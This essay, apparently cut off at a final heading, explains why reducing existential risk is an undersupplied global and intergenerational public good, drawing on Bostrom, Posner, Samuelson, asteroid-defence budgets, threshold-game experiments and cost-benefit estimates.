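# Existential risk reduction as an undersupplied global public good across generations

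## The argument and where it came from

Existential risks are dangers that could end the human species or permanently ruin its prospects. Since the early 2000s, a small group of philosophers and economists has argued that societies spend too little on reducing them, partly because a country that does so bears the whole cost but receives only a small share of the benefit. Making human extinction less likely protects everybody, including people in countries that paid nothing and people born centuries later. Economists call this kind of benefit a public good, and they expect markets, and governments acting separately, to provide too little of it.

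The standard definition comes from the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom. His *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013) counts a risk as existential if it threatens human extinction, or the permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential for a good future. Because the loss must be permanent, the two world wars and the 1918 influenza do not qualify. Each killed tens of millions of people, but they barely show on a graph of world population, and humanity recovered. A collapse from which civilisation never recovered would count even if some people survived, and so would a technologically advanced future that had gone badly and irreversibly wrong. Bostrom reports that people who have studied the question typically put the total risk this century at 10 to 20 per cent, but he warns that these estimates rest heavily on subjective judgement.

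### What makes a good public

A good is non-rival if one person's benefit leaves no less for anyone else. It is non-excludable if nobody can keep the people who do not pay from benefiting. Crossing the two properties gives four kinds of good:

| | Excludable | Non-excludable |
|---|---|---|
| **Rival** | Private good: a loaf of bread | Common good: fish in the open sea |
| **Non-rival** | Club good: a subscription television channel | Public good: the eradication of smallpox |

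The eradication of smallpox in 1980 is also a *global* public good, one whose benefits reach people in all countries. The UN's 2020 *Human Development Report* cites it, along with the Montreal Protocol to protect the ozone layer, as an achievement of countries acting together. A child born in Chad today is safe from smallpox whatever Chad paid towards the campaign, and that child's safety takes nothing away from a child in Norway. Since neither child was alive in 1980, eradication is an intergenerational public good as well.

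Safety from extinction has both properties of a public good about as clearly as anything can. Deflecting an asteroid would protect everyone on Earth, and there would be no way to exclude people who did not pay for it. The public-goods argument is weaker for some of the other outcomes in Bostrom's definition. A permanent worldwide tyranny would presumably count as an existential catastrophe, but the tyrants would not benefit from its prevention.

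### The steps of the argument

Spelled out, the argument runs:

1. Safety from existential catastrophe is non-rival and non-excludable.
2. Anyone who pays for some of it therefore gets only part of the benefit.
3. Those who could pay act mainly on their own share of the benefit.
4. Most of the people who benefit live in other countries or are not yet born.
5. So the world supplies too little of it.

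"Too little" here means below the level at which one more dollar of spending brings one dollar of benefit, counting everyone who benefits. Suppose a $5 billion network of telescopes would be worth $1 billion to each of ten countries. Together they would gain $10 billion, but no country would recoup the cost of building it alone. If each considers only its own gain, and they don't agree to share the cost, nobody builds the telescopes.

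The assumption about motives is the most open to dispute, because it concerns how people behave rather than what kind of good safety is. Governments give foreign aid, and parents leave money to their children. If every government cared about foreigners and the unborn as much as about its own citizens, safety would still be a public good, but the world might have plenty of it. The claim about where the beneficiaries are determines the size of the shortfall, and its two parts are independent. Countries would spend too little on each other's safety even if no further generations were coming, and a single world government, with no foreigners to free-ride on it, could still neglect future generations.

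### Two explanations for neglect

In 2002, Bostrom wrote in a single sentence that reductions in existential risk are global public goods, so the market may undersupply them. He expanded the point to a paragraph in 2013. Reducing existential risk is non-excludable and non-rivalrous, he writes, and economic theory suggests that markets tend to undersupply such goods because each producer of safety, even a large nation, could capture only a small portion of its value. He argues that the situation is worse than with many other global public goods because the benefits are "pan-generational", meaning that they reach all or almost all later generations. As a result, "even a world state may capture only a small fraction of the benefits", namely the part that goes to people now alive. He adds that future people would pay astronomical sums for a little more effort on their behalf if they could trade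 with the present.

The size of that fraction depends on how one counts future lives. Bostrom's most conservative figure for the future is 10^16 human lives on Earth, and the 8 billion people alive today are less than a millionth of that. The fraction is much larger if future benefits are discounted, meaning that a benefit counts for less with each year it is delayed. With a steady population and a discount rate of 1 per cent a year, people now alive would hold very roughly a third of the total benefit, and at 5 per cent well over half. Bostrom's remark about the world state therefore holds only if future lives count for nearly as much as present ones, which he assumes for simplicity.

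Later writers mostly condensed this paragraph. In a report on existential risk, the Future of Humanity Institute (2017), the Oxford centre that Bostrom directed, kept the international half, arguing that individual nations will tend to underinvest in disaster risk reduction because such reduction is a global public good. The philosopher Toby Ord, also at Oxford, brought the subject to a much wider readership with his book *The Precipice* (2020). The economist and politician Andrew Leigh, in the Australian Treasury's *Address at Giblin Lecture, University of Tasmania* (2026), credits Ord with observing that existential risk combines the difficulties of global coordination with those of policy across generations.

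A different explanation dates from about the same time. Richard Posner, an American judge and a founder of the economic analysis of law, published *Catastrophe: Risk and Response* in 2004. The book covers asteroid impacts, particle accelerator accidents, abrupt climate change and bioterrorism. According to Parson's review *The Big One* (2007), Posner held that all of these get less attention than their severity warrants, partly because psychological, cultural and social factors make it hard to think clearly about them. At a seminar summarized by the research institute Resources for the Future in *Environmental Catastrophe and Cost-Benefit Analysis* (2005), he called one such factor an "imagination cost", because the hazards are "too weird for most people to take seriously".

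Ord has offered much the same diagnosis. Lacey reports in *Philosopher Toby Ord on Existential Risk and the Future of Humanity* that Ord told a seminar no one can imagine such an event "happening on their watch".

Failures of imagination and free-riding can both keep spending on existential risk too low, and Bostrom lists cognitive biases and free-rider problems among the barriers to action. If failures of imagination were the only cause, a near miss or a good documentary might raise spending to the right level, but the public-goods argument implies that even governments that understood the danger perfectly would spend too little, because each would wait for the others to act.

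Low spending alone cannot settle which explanation matters more, and Ord's best-known comparisons show only that spending is low. He told the same seminar that the world spends less on securing its long-term potential than on ice cream, and suggested starting with 1 per cent of global GDP. Wiblin, Koehler and Harris (2020), in *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity's potential futures*, took another comparison from his book: the Biological Weapons Convention had four employees and a smaller budget than an average McDonald's. These figures make undersupply plausible, but they do not show what another dollar would have achieved or why nobody spent it.

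### The price of an asteroid

The early writers tried to go beyond striking comparisons when they discussed asteroids, because asteroid strikes are the only one of Posner's four risks whose frequency can be estimated objectively. Parson gives the usual figures. A 10-kilometre asteroid, large enough to kill most or all people, strikes every 50 to 100 million years, and an asteroid of one to two kilometres strikes every 100,000 to one million years.

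Posner started with the roughly $4 million a year spent on assessing and avoiding asteroids, and calculated how likely an impact would have to be for the expected loss to equal that spending. He valued the loss from human extinction at $600 trillion by taking 6 billion deaths, doubling the number to allow for future lives, and using a deliberately low $50,000 per life. Dividing the spending by this loss gives a yearly probability on the order of 1 in 100 million. That is close to the real odds, so by this calculation the budget looked about right. He then repeated the exercise for a two-kilometre asteroid that kills 1.5 billion people, using a more conventional $2 million per life. The budget now implied odds of about 1 in 800 million a year, when the best estimate was about 1 in 250,000. Posner concluded that governments should spend more.

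Parson objects that the method compares totals, while the right level of spending depends on what the next dollar achieves. Suppose that spending *E* reduces the probability of disaster to *P* = *kE*^(−*a*), where *k* is a constant and *a* measures how strongly the risk responds to spending. The best level of spending is then *a* times the expected loss, and Posner's comparison is exact only when *a* equals 1. If spending barely reduces the risk, *a* is close to zero and little spending is justified, however terrible the disaster. Parson still finds the conclusion about asteroids persuasive. The expected loss is more than a thousand times current spending, so *a* would have to be tiny to overturn that conclusion.

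Matheny (2007), in *Reducing the Risk of Human Extinction*, estimated that a $20 billion system for detecting and deflecting asteroids would save 8 billion life-years in expectation, at $2.50 each. The 8 billion comes from multiplying a very small change in probability by a very large number of future life-years. If 10 billion people live on Earth for another 1.6 million years, they will live 16 quadrillion life-years in total. A system that halves a one-in-a-million chance of extinction this century saves, on average, one two-millionth of them.

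Constant discounting changes the result enormously, because a steady yearly stream that goes on for ever is then worth only the yearly amount divided by the rate. With the same inputs:

| Discount rate | Future life-years, as counted today | Expected life-years saved | Cost per life-year |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16 quadrillion | 8 billion | $2.50 |
| 1 per cent | 1 trillion | 500,000 | $40,000 |
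| 5 per cent | 200 billion | 100,000 | $200,000 |

Only the $2.50 is Matheny's own figure. The two discounted costs come from dividing 10 billion life-years a year by the discount rate, taking one two-millionth of the result, and dividing the $20 billion by that number. American health policy commonly treats about $100,000 as an acceptable price for a year of life, so the system is extremely good value without discounting, decent value at 1 per cent and doubtful value at 5 per cent. The calculation also assumes that the system works. Wiblin and colleagues, citing Ord's book, report that no deflection method yet proposed would work on an asteroid big enough to cause human extinction. The case for spending on the largest asteroids is therefore weaker than $2.50 suggests, at least until someone invents a better method. Newberry later built directly on Matheny's estimate in *How cost effective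 are efforts to detect near Earth Objects*.

Matheny also estimated that present lives alone would justify spending $16 to $32 billion a year on asteroid defence, when the United States was spending $4 million. A rough check uses Parson's figures, in which asteroids of all sizes cause an expected 1,000 to 10,000 deaths a year worldwide, nearly all from the rarest and largest strikes. A typical rich-country figure for the value of a statistical life (the sum implied by what people pay for small reductions in their risk of dying) is $5 million. At that value, preventing these deaths would be worth $5 to $50 billion a year, a range that includes Matheny's.

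The same check reveals a difficulty for the public-goods argument. Americans were a little under a twentieth of the world's population, so their own share of that expected loss was roughly $200 million to $2 billion a year. Protection would have been worth less than that to them, since no system would remove the whole risk, but even the low figure is at least fifty times what their government spent. A country that ignored foreigners and future people, and bought only the protection its own citizens would have paid for, would probably have spent much more than $4 million. Free-riding can explain why the United States did not spend $16 billion on everyone's behalf, but not why it spent so little on its own behalf. Posner's imagination cost seems a better explanation for that part of the gap.

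### Great value and undersupply are separate claims

Writers on existential risk often conflate the claim that reducing the risk is enormously valuable with the claim that the world undersupplies it. Bostrom comes close to this when he writes that a moral case can be made that existential risk reduction is "strictly more important ...".

To argue that reducing existential risk is enormously valuable, Bostrom multiplies the number of lives the future could hold by the reduction in risk. His argument does not mention public goods. If the future could hold 10^16 lives, then cutting the risk by a millionth of one percentage point is worth at least a hundred times as much as saving a million people. Bostrom assumes that the value of lives adds up, and that a life counts the same whenever it is lived and whether or not the person already exists. Many people reject at least one of those assumptions.

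A public good can be undersupplied even when its total value is modest. In the telescope example, the total gain was $10 billion, a modest sum for ten countries, and they still went without. The shortfall came from the gap between each country's share of the gain and the total, which can exist even when the total is fairly small. Great value does not guarantee undersupply either. As Parson points out, if no available measure can reduce the probability of a catastrophe, the right amount to spend on avoiding it is zero. This may currently be true of deflecting the very largest asteroids.

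A person who gives no weight to people not yet born can accept that countries spend too little on each other's safety. But that person has to reject Bostrom's point about the world state, because on this view a world state would already answer to everyone whose interests count.

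## Why each country pays for too little

In the telescope example, countries had to build the whole network or nothing. Usually they can choose how much protection to buy. In *The Pure Theory of Public Expenditure* (1954), the economist Paul Samuelson worked out how much they should buy. The amount of a public good is efficient when everyone's marginal benefits add up to the marginal cost. A person's marginal benefit is what the next unit is worth to them, and the marginal cost is what that unit costs to produce.

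Samuelson later described the paper as a mathematical version of a theory that Italian, Austrian and Scandinavian writers had been developing for 75 years. Bergstrom (1993), in *Benefit-Cost Analysis and Distortionary Taxes*, calls the condition the fundamental rule of benefit-cost analysis, provided that taxes do not distort the economy. If raising a dollar of tax does more than a dollar's worth of harm, a public good's benefits must exceed its monetary cost by enough to cover the extra harm.

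Samuelson's condition also applies to private goods, as James Buchanan points out in *Pure and Impure Public Goods*. Your bread is worth nothing to anyone else, so the sum of marginal benefits contains only your own. If you buy bread until the next loaf is worth just its price to you, you satisfy the condition without thinking about other people. For safety from extinction, the sum includes the benefits to 8 billion people, so a government that counts only the benefits to its own citizens buys too little.

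### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose the risk of an existential catastrophe is 1% × e^(−*X*), where *X* is the world's total spending on prevention in trillions of dollars. Each extra trillion then removes about 63 per cent of the remaining risk. A catastrophe would cost the people now alive $1,000 trillion, or about $125,000 each, which is far below the usual values of a statistical life. With no spending, the expected loss is 1 per cent of the $1,000 trillion, or $10 trillion.

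The first dollar of prevention reduces the world's expected loss by $10. Later dollars achieve less because less risk remains. After *X* trillion dollars of spending, the next dollar reduces the expected loss by $10 × e^(−*X*). The world should keep spending until that reduction falls to $1, which happens at *X* = ln 10, or about $2.3 trillion. The remaining risk is then 0.1 per cent.

A self-interested country that would bear 25 per cent of the loss gets $2.50 in benefits from the first dollar it spends. It stops spending at ln 2.5, or about $0.92 trillion, which leaves a risk of 0.4 per cent. A country that would bear 5 per cent of the loss gets only 50 cents from the first dollar, so it spends nothing.

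If the 25 per cent country has the largest stake, it pays alone. A country with a 20 per cent stake would have spent ln 2, or about $0.69 trillion, if nobody else had paid. But once the 25 per cent country has spent $0.92 trillion, another dollar would reduce the 20 per cent country's expected loss by only 80 cents, so it free-rides. The free-riders' combined expected loss falls from $7.5 trillion to $3 trillion at no cost to them, while the country that pays spends $0.92 trillion to reduce its own expected loss by $1.5 trillion.

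| | World spending | Remaining risk | Spending plus expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody pays | $0 | 1 per cent | $10 trillion |
| The 25 per cent country pays alone | $0.92 trillion | 0.4 per cent | $4.9 trillion |
| Efficient spending | $2.3 trillion | 0.1 per cent | $3.3 trillion |

The only country that pays leaves the risk at four times the efficient level, yet the world still gets about three-quarters of the possible gain. If twenty countries each had 5 per cent of the stakes, the efficient amount of spending would be the same, but nobody would pay, so the world would gain nothing. The shortfall therefore depends heavily on how concentrated the stakes are.

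The shortfall depends less on how bad the catastrophe is. If the loss were ten times as large, efficient spending would rise to about $4.6 trillion and the 25 per cent country's spending to about $3.2 trillion. The gap would still be $1.4 trillion, and the risk would still be four times the efficient level. The gap stays the same under the exponential formula, but other formulas would give different gaps. A worse catastrophe can even shrink the problem by giving smaller countries a reason to pay. With ten times the loss, a 5 per cent country would gain $5 from the first dollar it spent.

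### Largest effort, smallest effort or total

The example treats safety as a summation good, meaning that its level depends on the total of all efforts, so a dollar from Chad does as much as a dollar from the United States. The American economist Jack Hirshleifer pointed out in 1983 that many public goods work differently. The level of a best-shot good depends on the largest single effort, and the level of a weakest-link good on the smallest. He illustrated the weakest link with a low-lying island where each inhabitant maintains a stretch of the sea wall, and the water comes in at the lowest point. Scott Barrett, an economist at Columbia University, later applied these distinctions to global public goods. He classed smallpox eradication as a weakest-link good because the virus could spread again from any country that still had it.

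Weakest-link goods leave little room for free-riding. Suppose that each country in the worked example has to maintain its own defences, that the world is only as safe as its least-defended country, and that each country's costs are in proportion to its stake. A country with a 5 per cent stake then pays 5 cents towards each dollar of worldwide protection and gets 5 per cent of the benefit. If every other country pays its share of the efficient $2.3 trillion, this country will want to pay its share too, because spending less on its own defences would make it less safe. But if one country cannot pay or does not care, the others' extra spending is wasted. If that country is too poor to pay, richer countries gain by paying for its defences.

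A best-shot good needs only one willing payer. In *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), Mancur Olson called a group "privileged" if at least one member gains enough from a good to provide it alone. In *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues apply the idea to great powers, which may supply a global public good while pursuing their own interests. The world in the example is privileged because the 25 per cent country pays regardless of what the others do. But a privileged group may still get too little, because its largest member stops paying when its own benefit runs out.

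### Who pays for asteroid defence

Deflecting an asteroid is close to a pure best-shot good, because one successful mission is enough. Finding asteroids is more of a summation good, because telescopes in different places add to each other's observations. The United States has long been the main funder of both. A 2005 law required NASA to do more, but for the next five years its asteroid surveys got less than the $4 million a year that Posner had thought too low, and less than the travel budget for NASA headquarters staff, according to The Planetary Society's *How NASA's Planetary Defense Budget Grew By More Than 4000%*. The White House proposed a fivefold increase in 2010, and about a decade later annual funding was $150 million.

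It has since doubled. NASA's *FY 2026 Budget Technical Supplement* (2025) lists $296.7 million for planetary defence in fiscal year 2024, most of it for NEO Surveyor, a space telescope designed to find dangerous asteroids. For 2026 the White House requested $266.3 million for the telescope, and Congress provided $300 million, as Kiraly (2026) reports in *You just saved NASA's budget*. The $300 million is a little over 1 per cent of NASA's regular budget.

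These sums are now about what the theory of privileged groups would predict. The earlier rough estimate put the expected annual loss from asteroids at $200 million to $2 billion for Americans and $5 to $50 billion for the whole world. Spending of about $300 million falls within the first range and far below the second. The comparison is crude, but the United States appears to be buying protection for itself and letting others share it.

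The history fits the theory less well. American spending on asteroid defense rose more than seventyfold between 2009 and 2024, although asteroids were about as dangerous in both years. Something besides free-riding, perhaps Posner's "imagination cost", must have kept spending low before.

The increase may not last either. NASA planned for planetary defence funding to fall to $81 million in 2028, as spending on the NEO Surveyor telescope declines. *House Appropriators Reject Deep Cuts to NASA in FY2027* reports that a House committee's bill calls for at least $283.7 million for the telescope in 2027. The full House had not passed the bill by mid-November (Smith 2026, *Senate Appropriations CJS Subcommittee Proposes $24.9 Billion for NASA in FY2027*).

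Europe also pays for work on asteroid deflection, although the simplest version of the model predicts that only the United States would. Europe's Hera spacecraft has reached the Didymos pair of asteroids, according to ESA's *Hera spacecraft in ‘rectangular orbit’ around target asteroids*. It will study the result of a 2022 deflection test in which NASA deliberately crashed a probe into the smaller asteroid. European governments may value the extra safety enough to pay for it, but the mission also brings them science, contracts and prestige, which they do not have to share equally with the rest of the world.

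### When one defector is enough

The arms race in Bostrom's example is much harder to solve, because a single defector can undo any agreement. Suppose ten states could each abandon a dangerous weapons programme, and the 1 per cent risk from the worked example disappears only if all ten do so. Each would bear a tenth of the loss, so the risk costs each $1 trillion in expectation. If the military advantage of carrying on is worth less than that to every state, each will stop as long as it trusts the others to stop. But if one state values the advantage at $2 trillion, it will carry on, and the other nine will have given up their programmes without removing the risk.

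Disarmament is a weakest-link good, but states also have an incentive to defect. A country that failed to vaccinate against smallpox gained little except the money it saved, whereas a state that secretly keeps its weapons gains most when everyone else has disarmed. A privileged group does not help, because no state can supply the others' restraint. Inspections can reassure states that would stop if they trusted the rest, but they do not remove the defector's gain. The other nine could pay the defector to stop, but this would give every state a reason to threaten to defect. Restraint in developing AI may be difficult for the same reason.

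### How a known threshold changes the problem

In the worked example, a country gains by free-riding because risk rises smoothly as spending falls, so each dollar it withholds makes it only slightly less safe. Suppose instead that catastrophe is certain if the world's total spending falls below some known level, and impossible otherwise. If the other countries have paid everything except the last share, the country that owes it can save that money only by bringing the catastrophe on itself.

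If avoiding the catastrophe is worth much more than it costs, each country wants to pay its share as long as the others pay theirs. Barrett, in *Climate treaties and approaching catastrophes*, writes that "nature herself enforces an agreement to avoid catastrophe". Countries face a coordination problem, like choosing which side of the road to drive on. They can still fail, because one country's share is wasted if nobody else pays. But a treaty only has to give each country confidence that the others will pay, and does not need to punish those who refuse.

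Manfred Milinski and colleagues tested a game of this kind in *The collective-risk social dilemma and the prevention of simulated dangerous climate change* (2008). They gave six players €40 each. In each of ten rounds, every player put €0, €2 or €4 into a common fund, which had to reach €120 by the end. If it did, the players kept the money they had left, and the fund paid for a newspaper advertisement about climate change. If it fell short, they had a 90, 50 or 10 per cent chance of losing the money they had left, depending on the version of the game.

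An equal share of the target is €20. When the probability of loss is 90 per cent and the other five players pay their shares, a player who also pays keeps €20, while one who pays nothing keeps an average of €4. Paying is clearly better, but only five of the ten groups reached the target. One group in ten reached it when the probability of loss was 50 per cent, and none did at 10 per cent. *Resource heterogeneity leads to unjust effort distribution in climate change mitigation*, which repeated the 90 per cent version as its baseline, also reports that only about half the original groups succeeded even in the worst case.

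Only the 90 per cent version is good evidence of undersupply. At 10 per cent, a group had to pay €120 to avoid an expected loss of €24, so the groups that failed were right not to pay, leaving aside the value of the advertisement. At 50 per cent, the cost and the expected loss were equal. At 90 per cent, the expected loss was €216, and half of the groups still did not raise the €120.

Barrett and the economist Astrid Dannenberg got better results in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (2012). Their players could propose a group target and make non-binding pledges before they paid. Groups of ten bought chips that stood for cuts in emissions. Each player could buy up to ten cheap chips at 10 cents each and ten expensive ones at €1 each, and every chip bought paid 5 cents to each player. Each player lost €15 if the group fell short of a threshold of 150 chips. The group could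 reach the threshold if every player bought ten cheap chips and five expensive ones, for €6 each. Eight of ten groups reached it. When the threshold could lie anywhere between 100 and 200 chips, all ten groups failed. Uncertainty about the size of the loss did not have this effect.

The payoffs explain the collapse. If the threshold is equally likely to be anywhere between 100 and 200 chips, each additional chip in that range cuts the probability of catastrophe by one percentage point. The buyer gains 20 cents, 15 from the lower risk and 5 from the chip's payment, while the group as a whole gains €2. An expensive chip costs €1, so by Samuelson's condition the group should buy it, but no player acting alone would. Uncertainty brings back the free-rider problem because it spreads the threshold's effect across many chips.

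By the same arithmetic, if the range of possible thresholds is *w* chips wide, an extra chip is worth €15/*w* plus 5 cents to its buyer. This exceeds €1 only when *w* is less than about 16, so that is where the change happens. Barrett and Dannenberg tested whether behaviour changes across such a dividing line in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*. No group avoided catastrophe when the range was 140 to 160, but four in ten did when it was 145 to 155. Hurlstone, White and Newell (2025) cite these results in *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* as a reason to look for early warnings of climate tipping points, but the warnings would have to be very precise.

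### From players to governments

Hurlstone and colleagues ran an experiment with 240 people at an Australian university, in groups of six, with $40 for each person. When the threshold was known to be $120, the average chance of avoiding catastrophe was 90 per cent. When it could be anywhere between $0 and $240, the average chance was 42 per cent. When a warning halfway through the game narrowed the range to $108–132, it was 61 per cent, although with only ten groups per version that improvement could be due to chance.

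In the uncertain version, purely self-interested players would have contributed a total of about $11 per group, but the real groups contributed $101 on average. This counts against the assumption that people act only on their own share of the benefit. It does not show that governments are equally generous, since giving up a few dollars in a laboratory is much easier than asking voters for billions.

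Small-stakes games are best at showing how a change in the rules changes behaviour. Similar people with the same money cooperated much more when they knew where the threshold was, because of incentives that governments would also face. The success rates are a poor guide to how states would do. Governments can sign treaties, inspect each other and impose trade penalties, none of which the players could do. But governments also differ enormously in wealth, and a new one may not keep its predecessor's promises. Hurlstone and colleagues see a parallel with the Paris climate agreement, where countries pledged less than their collective goal required. In the study's games with an uncertain threshold, players also pledged less than they had proposed for the group, and then paid less than they had pledged. The resemblance is suggestive, but domestic politics could produce the same pattern in Paris.

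For existential risks, much depends on whether anyone can identify a threshold. If astronomers found an asteroid on a collision course, engineers could calculate roughly how hard a spacecraft would have to push it, and countries would know what they had to pay for. But nobody can say how much spending would be enough to prevent an engineered pandemic. Each extra dollar spent on prevention probably lowers the risk a little, as in the worked example, and each country can hope that someone else will pay it.

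## Why future people's interests are left out

Bostrom argues that even a world state would provide too little safety if it served only people alive today. Future people would gladly pay for more caution, but "obvious transaction difficulties" prevent this, because they would have to pay people who died before they were born.

The worked example can show how much spending the missing deal would add. In that example, a catastrophe would cost the living $1,000 trillion, and a world state serving them would spend $2.3 trillion. Suppose future people's stake is nine times as large, making the total loss $10,000 trillion. The first dollar then reduces the combined expected loss of present and future people by $100 instead of $10, and the world should keep spending until *X* = ln 100, or about $4.6 trillion.

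| | World spending | Remaining risk | Expected loss to the living | Expected loss to future people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody pays | $0 | 1 per cent | $10 trillion | $90 trillion |
| The 25 per cent country pays alone | $0.92 trillion | 0.4 per cent | $4 trillion | $36 trillion |
| World state serving the living | $2.3 trillion | 0.1 per cent | $1 trillion | $9 trillion |
| Efficient spending for all generations | $4.6 trillion | 0.01 per cent | $0.1 trillion | $0.9 trillion |

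Raising spending from $2.3 trillion to $4.6 trillion would reduce the expected loss to people alive today by only $0.9 trillion, leaving them $1.4 trillion worse off. Future people would gain $8.1 trillion. Both groups would be better off if future people paid the living any amount between $1.4 trillion and $8.1 trillion, but there is no way to send the payment.

The world state that ignores future people still cuts their expected loss from $90 trillion to $9 trillion, because anything that keeps the living from dying out also protects their descendants. Leaving future people out forfeits only about a tenth of the protection they could have had, even though nine-tenths of the stake is theirs. The forfeited share would be larger if extra spending lost its effect more slowly than the exponential formula implies, or if the catastrophe were too far in the future to hurt anyone now alive.

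### Passing the bill forward

Future people cannot pay people living now, but people living now can compensate themselves by leaving less to the future. *A World Climate Bank* (Broome and Foley 2016) illustrates this with two islands. Smog from Windward Island blows onto Leeward Island, and the wind is too strong for the Leeward Islanders to send anything back to pay for cleaner air. But if the Windward Islanders regularly float gifts downwind, they can cut their smog and keep some of the gifts as compensation, which can leave both islands better off.

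The present generation leaves its successors roads, cities and unused natural resources as well as greenhouse gases. It could build fewer roads and more wind farms while consuming as much as before. Broome and Foley propose a World Climate Bank that would sell bonds lasting perhaps 300 years. Investors would buy these bonds instead of funding conventional projects, and the bank would spend the money on cutting emissions and compensating people who lose from higher energy prices. The transfer from future generations would come from their inheriting less conventional capital, since repaying the bonds would only move money from future taxpayers to future bondholders. Pensions could make a similar transfer if the young gave more to the old now and collected from the next generation later.

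Lawlor (2016), in *The Absurdity of Economists’ Sacrifice-free Solutions to Climate Change*, objects that the proposal rests on assumptions open to challenge and could harm both present and future generations. If it did work for climate policy, though, it could also pay for preventing other catastrophes. In the worked example, the present generation needs $1.4 trillion in compensation, a little over 1 per cent of annual world output. Governments could plausibly pass a cost of that size on to future generations.

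Future people could not pay the living the "astronomical sums" that Bostrom imagines, because they cannot add to the goods available today, however much they might value our caution. The living can hold back only what they would otherwise have left behind, and Broome and Foley accept that the opportunities to move resources backwards in time limit the possible gain. A generation that ran down most of its capital would also leave its successors poorer and less able to deal with the next danger.

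Nothing holds the living to the bargain either, so they could run up the debt and spend the money on themselves. The swap appeals only to people who already want to leave something behind. Broome and Foley argue that most people do, since those with wealth usually leave some of it to their heirs when they could have turned it all into an annuity. Such parents might well think a lower risk of extinction a better legacy than another motorway, but a world state full of them would not have ignored future people in the first place.

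### People who may never exist

Some philosophers hold that an outcome can be worse only if it is worse for somebody. On this "person-affecting" view, if humanity died out in 2050, the people who would have been born in 2100 would lose nothing, because they would never exist. The extra $9,000 trillion stake in the worked example would then not count, and $2.3 trillion would be the right amount to spend.

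The economic theory behind Bostrom's missing trade has a related difficulty. Economists usually judge whether a situation is inefficient by comparing how the same people would fare under an alternative. Broome (2018), in *Efficiency and Future Generations*, points out that this comparison fails when a policy affects who will exist. A large change in energy policy, for example, affects where people live and whom they meet, and so eventually which children are born. Broome repairs the theory by redefining efficiency, but concedes that this makes the theory's lessons less important in practice. Extinction is the extreme case, since the people who would have paid for more safety exist only if humanity survives.

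Some future people still count under the person-affecting view. A child born in 2040 could die in a catastrophe in 2050, and that would be bad for the child. If the catastrophe came in 2150, nearly all its victims would be people not yet born. Research that protects them is an intergenerational public good even if the loss of the generations after them counts for nothing. However, the view excludes the 10^16 people who might have lived had the catastrophe not happened.

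### A game with later generations

The worked example also assumes that the living care only about themselves. *Cooperating with the future* (Hauser, Rand and colleagues, 2014) tested that assumption with a game in which groups of five people took turns as successive generations. The first group had a pool of 100 units, and each member could take up to 20. If the group took 50 or fewer, the pool refilled for the next group. If it took more, all later groups got nothing. After each generation there was an 80 per cent chance of another. Later players could not reward or punish earlier ones, so a selfish player would always take 20.

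When players decided individually, 68 per cent took no more than their fair share of 10 units. But of the 18 games that went on to a second generation, only 4 had a refilled pool. Two pools were left for the third generation and none for the fourth.

One greedy player was usually enough to ruin a pool. If four people take 10 units each and the fifth takes 20, the total is 60. Suppose for simplicity that 68 per cent of people always take 10 and the rest always take 20. A random group of five then has a 15 per cent chance of saving the pool.

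In another version, each player voted on how much to take, and everyone received the median vote. All 20 pools survived in every generation. Three restrained players could now overrule two greedy ones, which alone raises the chance of saving the pool to about 81 per cent on the same simplified assumptions. The share of players who chose 10 units or fewer also rose, to 88 per cent, which takes the chance to almost 99 per cent. Hauser and colleagues suggest that voting reassured people who were willing to hold back but feared that others would take advantage.

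The vote had to bind all five players, because when it bound only three, the other two could still exhaust the pool. In simulations of longer games, which drew at random on the players' real decisions, 84 per cent of pools survived 15 generations when the vote bound everyone and 1.5 per cent when it bound only three players. Lohse and Waichman (2020), in *The effects of contemporaneous peer punishment on cooperation with the future*, let players in a similar game punish members of their own generation and found that this remedy helped only partly.

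Voting worked because most players were willing to give up half of what they could have taken for strangers who could never repay them. Selfish voters would have emptied the pool. A world state that answered to voters like these players might do more for future people than the worked example suggests. Hauser and colleagues note that countries today are closer to the players under partial voting, which they compare with the Kyoto Protocol on climate change. Most of the pools were lost because players in the same generation failed to coordinate, not because most of them were indifferent to the next group.

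Generosity is easier in the game than in real policy. The players knew the threshold, which also helped in the climate games, and the next group would probably arrive soon.

### What living Americans would buy for themselves

The most serious challenge to Bostrom's second step is that it may be unnecessary, even if his reasoning is sound. Shulman and Thornley argue in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* that the United States should spend far more on preventing catastrophes even if future generations do not matter at all.

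Shulman and Thornley define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people. Combining Ord's estimates for AI, engineered pandemics and nuclear war gives a risk of at least 17 per cent over a century, or about 1.85 per cent over a decade. An average American would then have about a 1 per cent chance of dying in such a catastrophe within ten years, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident. Shulman and Thornley propose a package that includes better protective equipment, prototype vaccines, wastewater monitoring for new pathogens and AI safety research. They expect it to cost less than $400 billion over the decade and to cut the risk by at least 0.1 percentage points.

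A catastrophe would kill at least five-ninths of the world's people, so cutting its probability by 0.1 percentage points would save about 181,500 of 330 million Americans in expectation. At $7 million per life, the lowest figure the US Department of Transportation uses, that is worth $1.27 trillion. Discounting at 7 per cent a year for ten years reduces this to $646 billion. Americans already alive would gain about 80 per cent of the life-years saved, worth $517 billion, and people born in the meantime would gain the rest. The package's benefits therefore exceed its cost even without counting foreigners, future people or smaller disasters.

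Most of these inputs are cautious, but the 0.1-point reduction is a guess. Shulman and Thornley defend it by imagining a huge number of worlds like ours and claiming the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in a thousand. To be worth $400 billion to living Americans, the package would have to cut the risk by about 0.08 points, or a twenty-fifth of the 1.85 per cent. That seems achievable, but nobody has measured the package's effect. With their preferred estimate of 0.5 points, a higher value per life and a 3 per cent discount rate, the benefits are more than 20 times the cost.

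Ord was sympathetic but doubted that the calculation would secure enough money. In an online discussion of the chapter, he pointed out that governments should judge each part of a package separately, because if the whole barely passes the test, some parts probably fail it. He added that Britain has about a fifth of America's population and puts a much lower value on a statistical life, so the same package would be worth roughly a twenty-fifth as much to Britain. Even a package worth 20 times its cost to the United States would therefore not quite be worth it for Britain alone. Thornley replied that the main calculation was deliberately conservative and that smaller countries could share the cost.

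### Does the longtermist argument overshoot?

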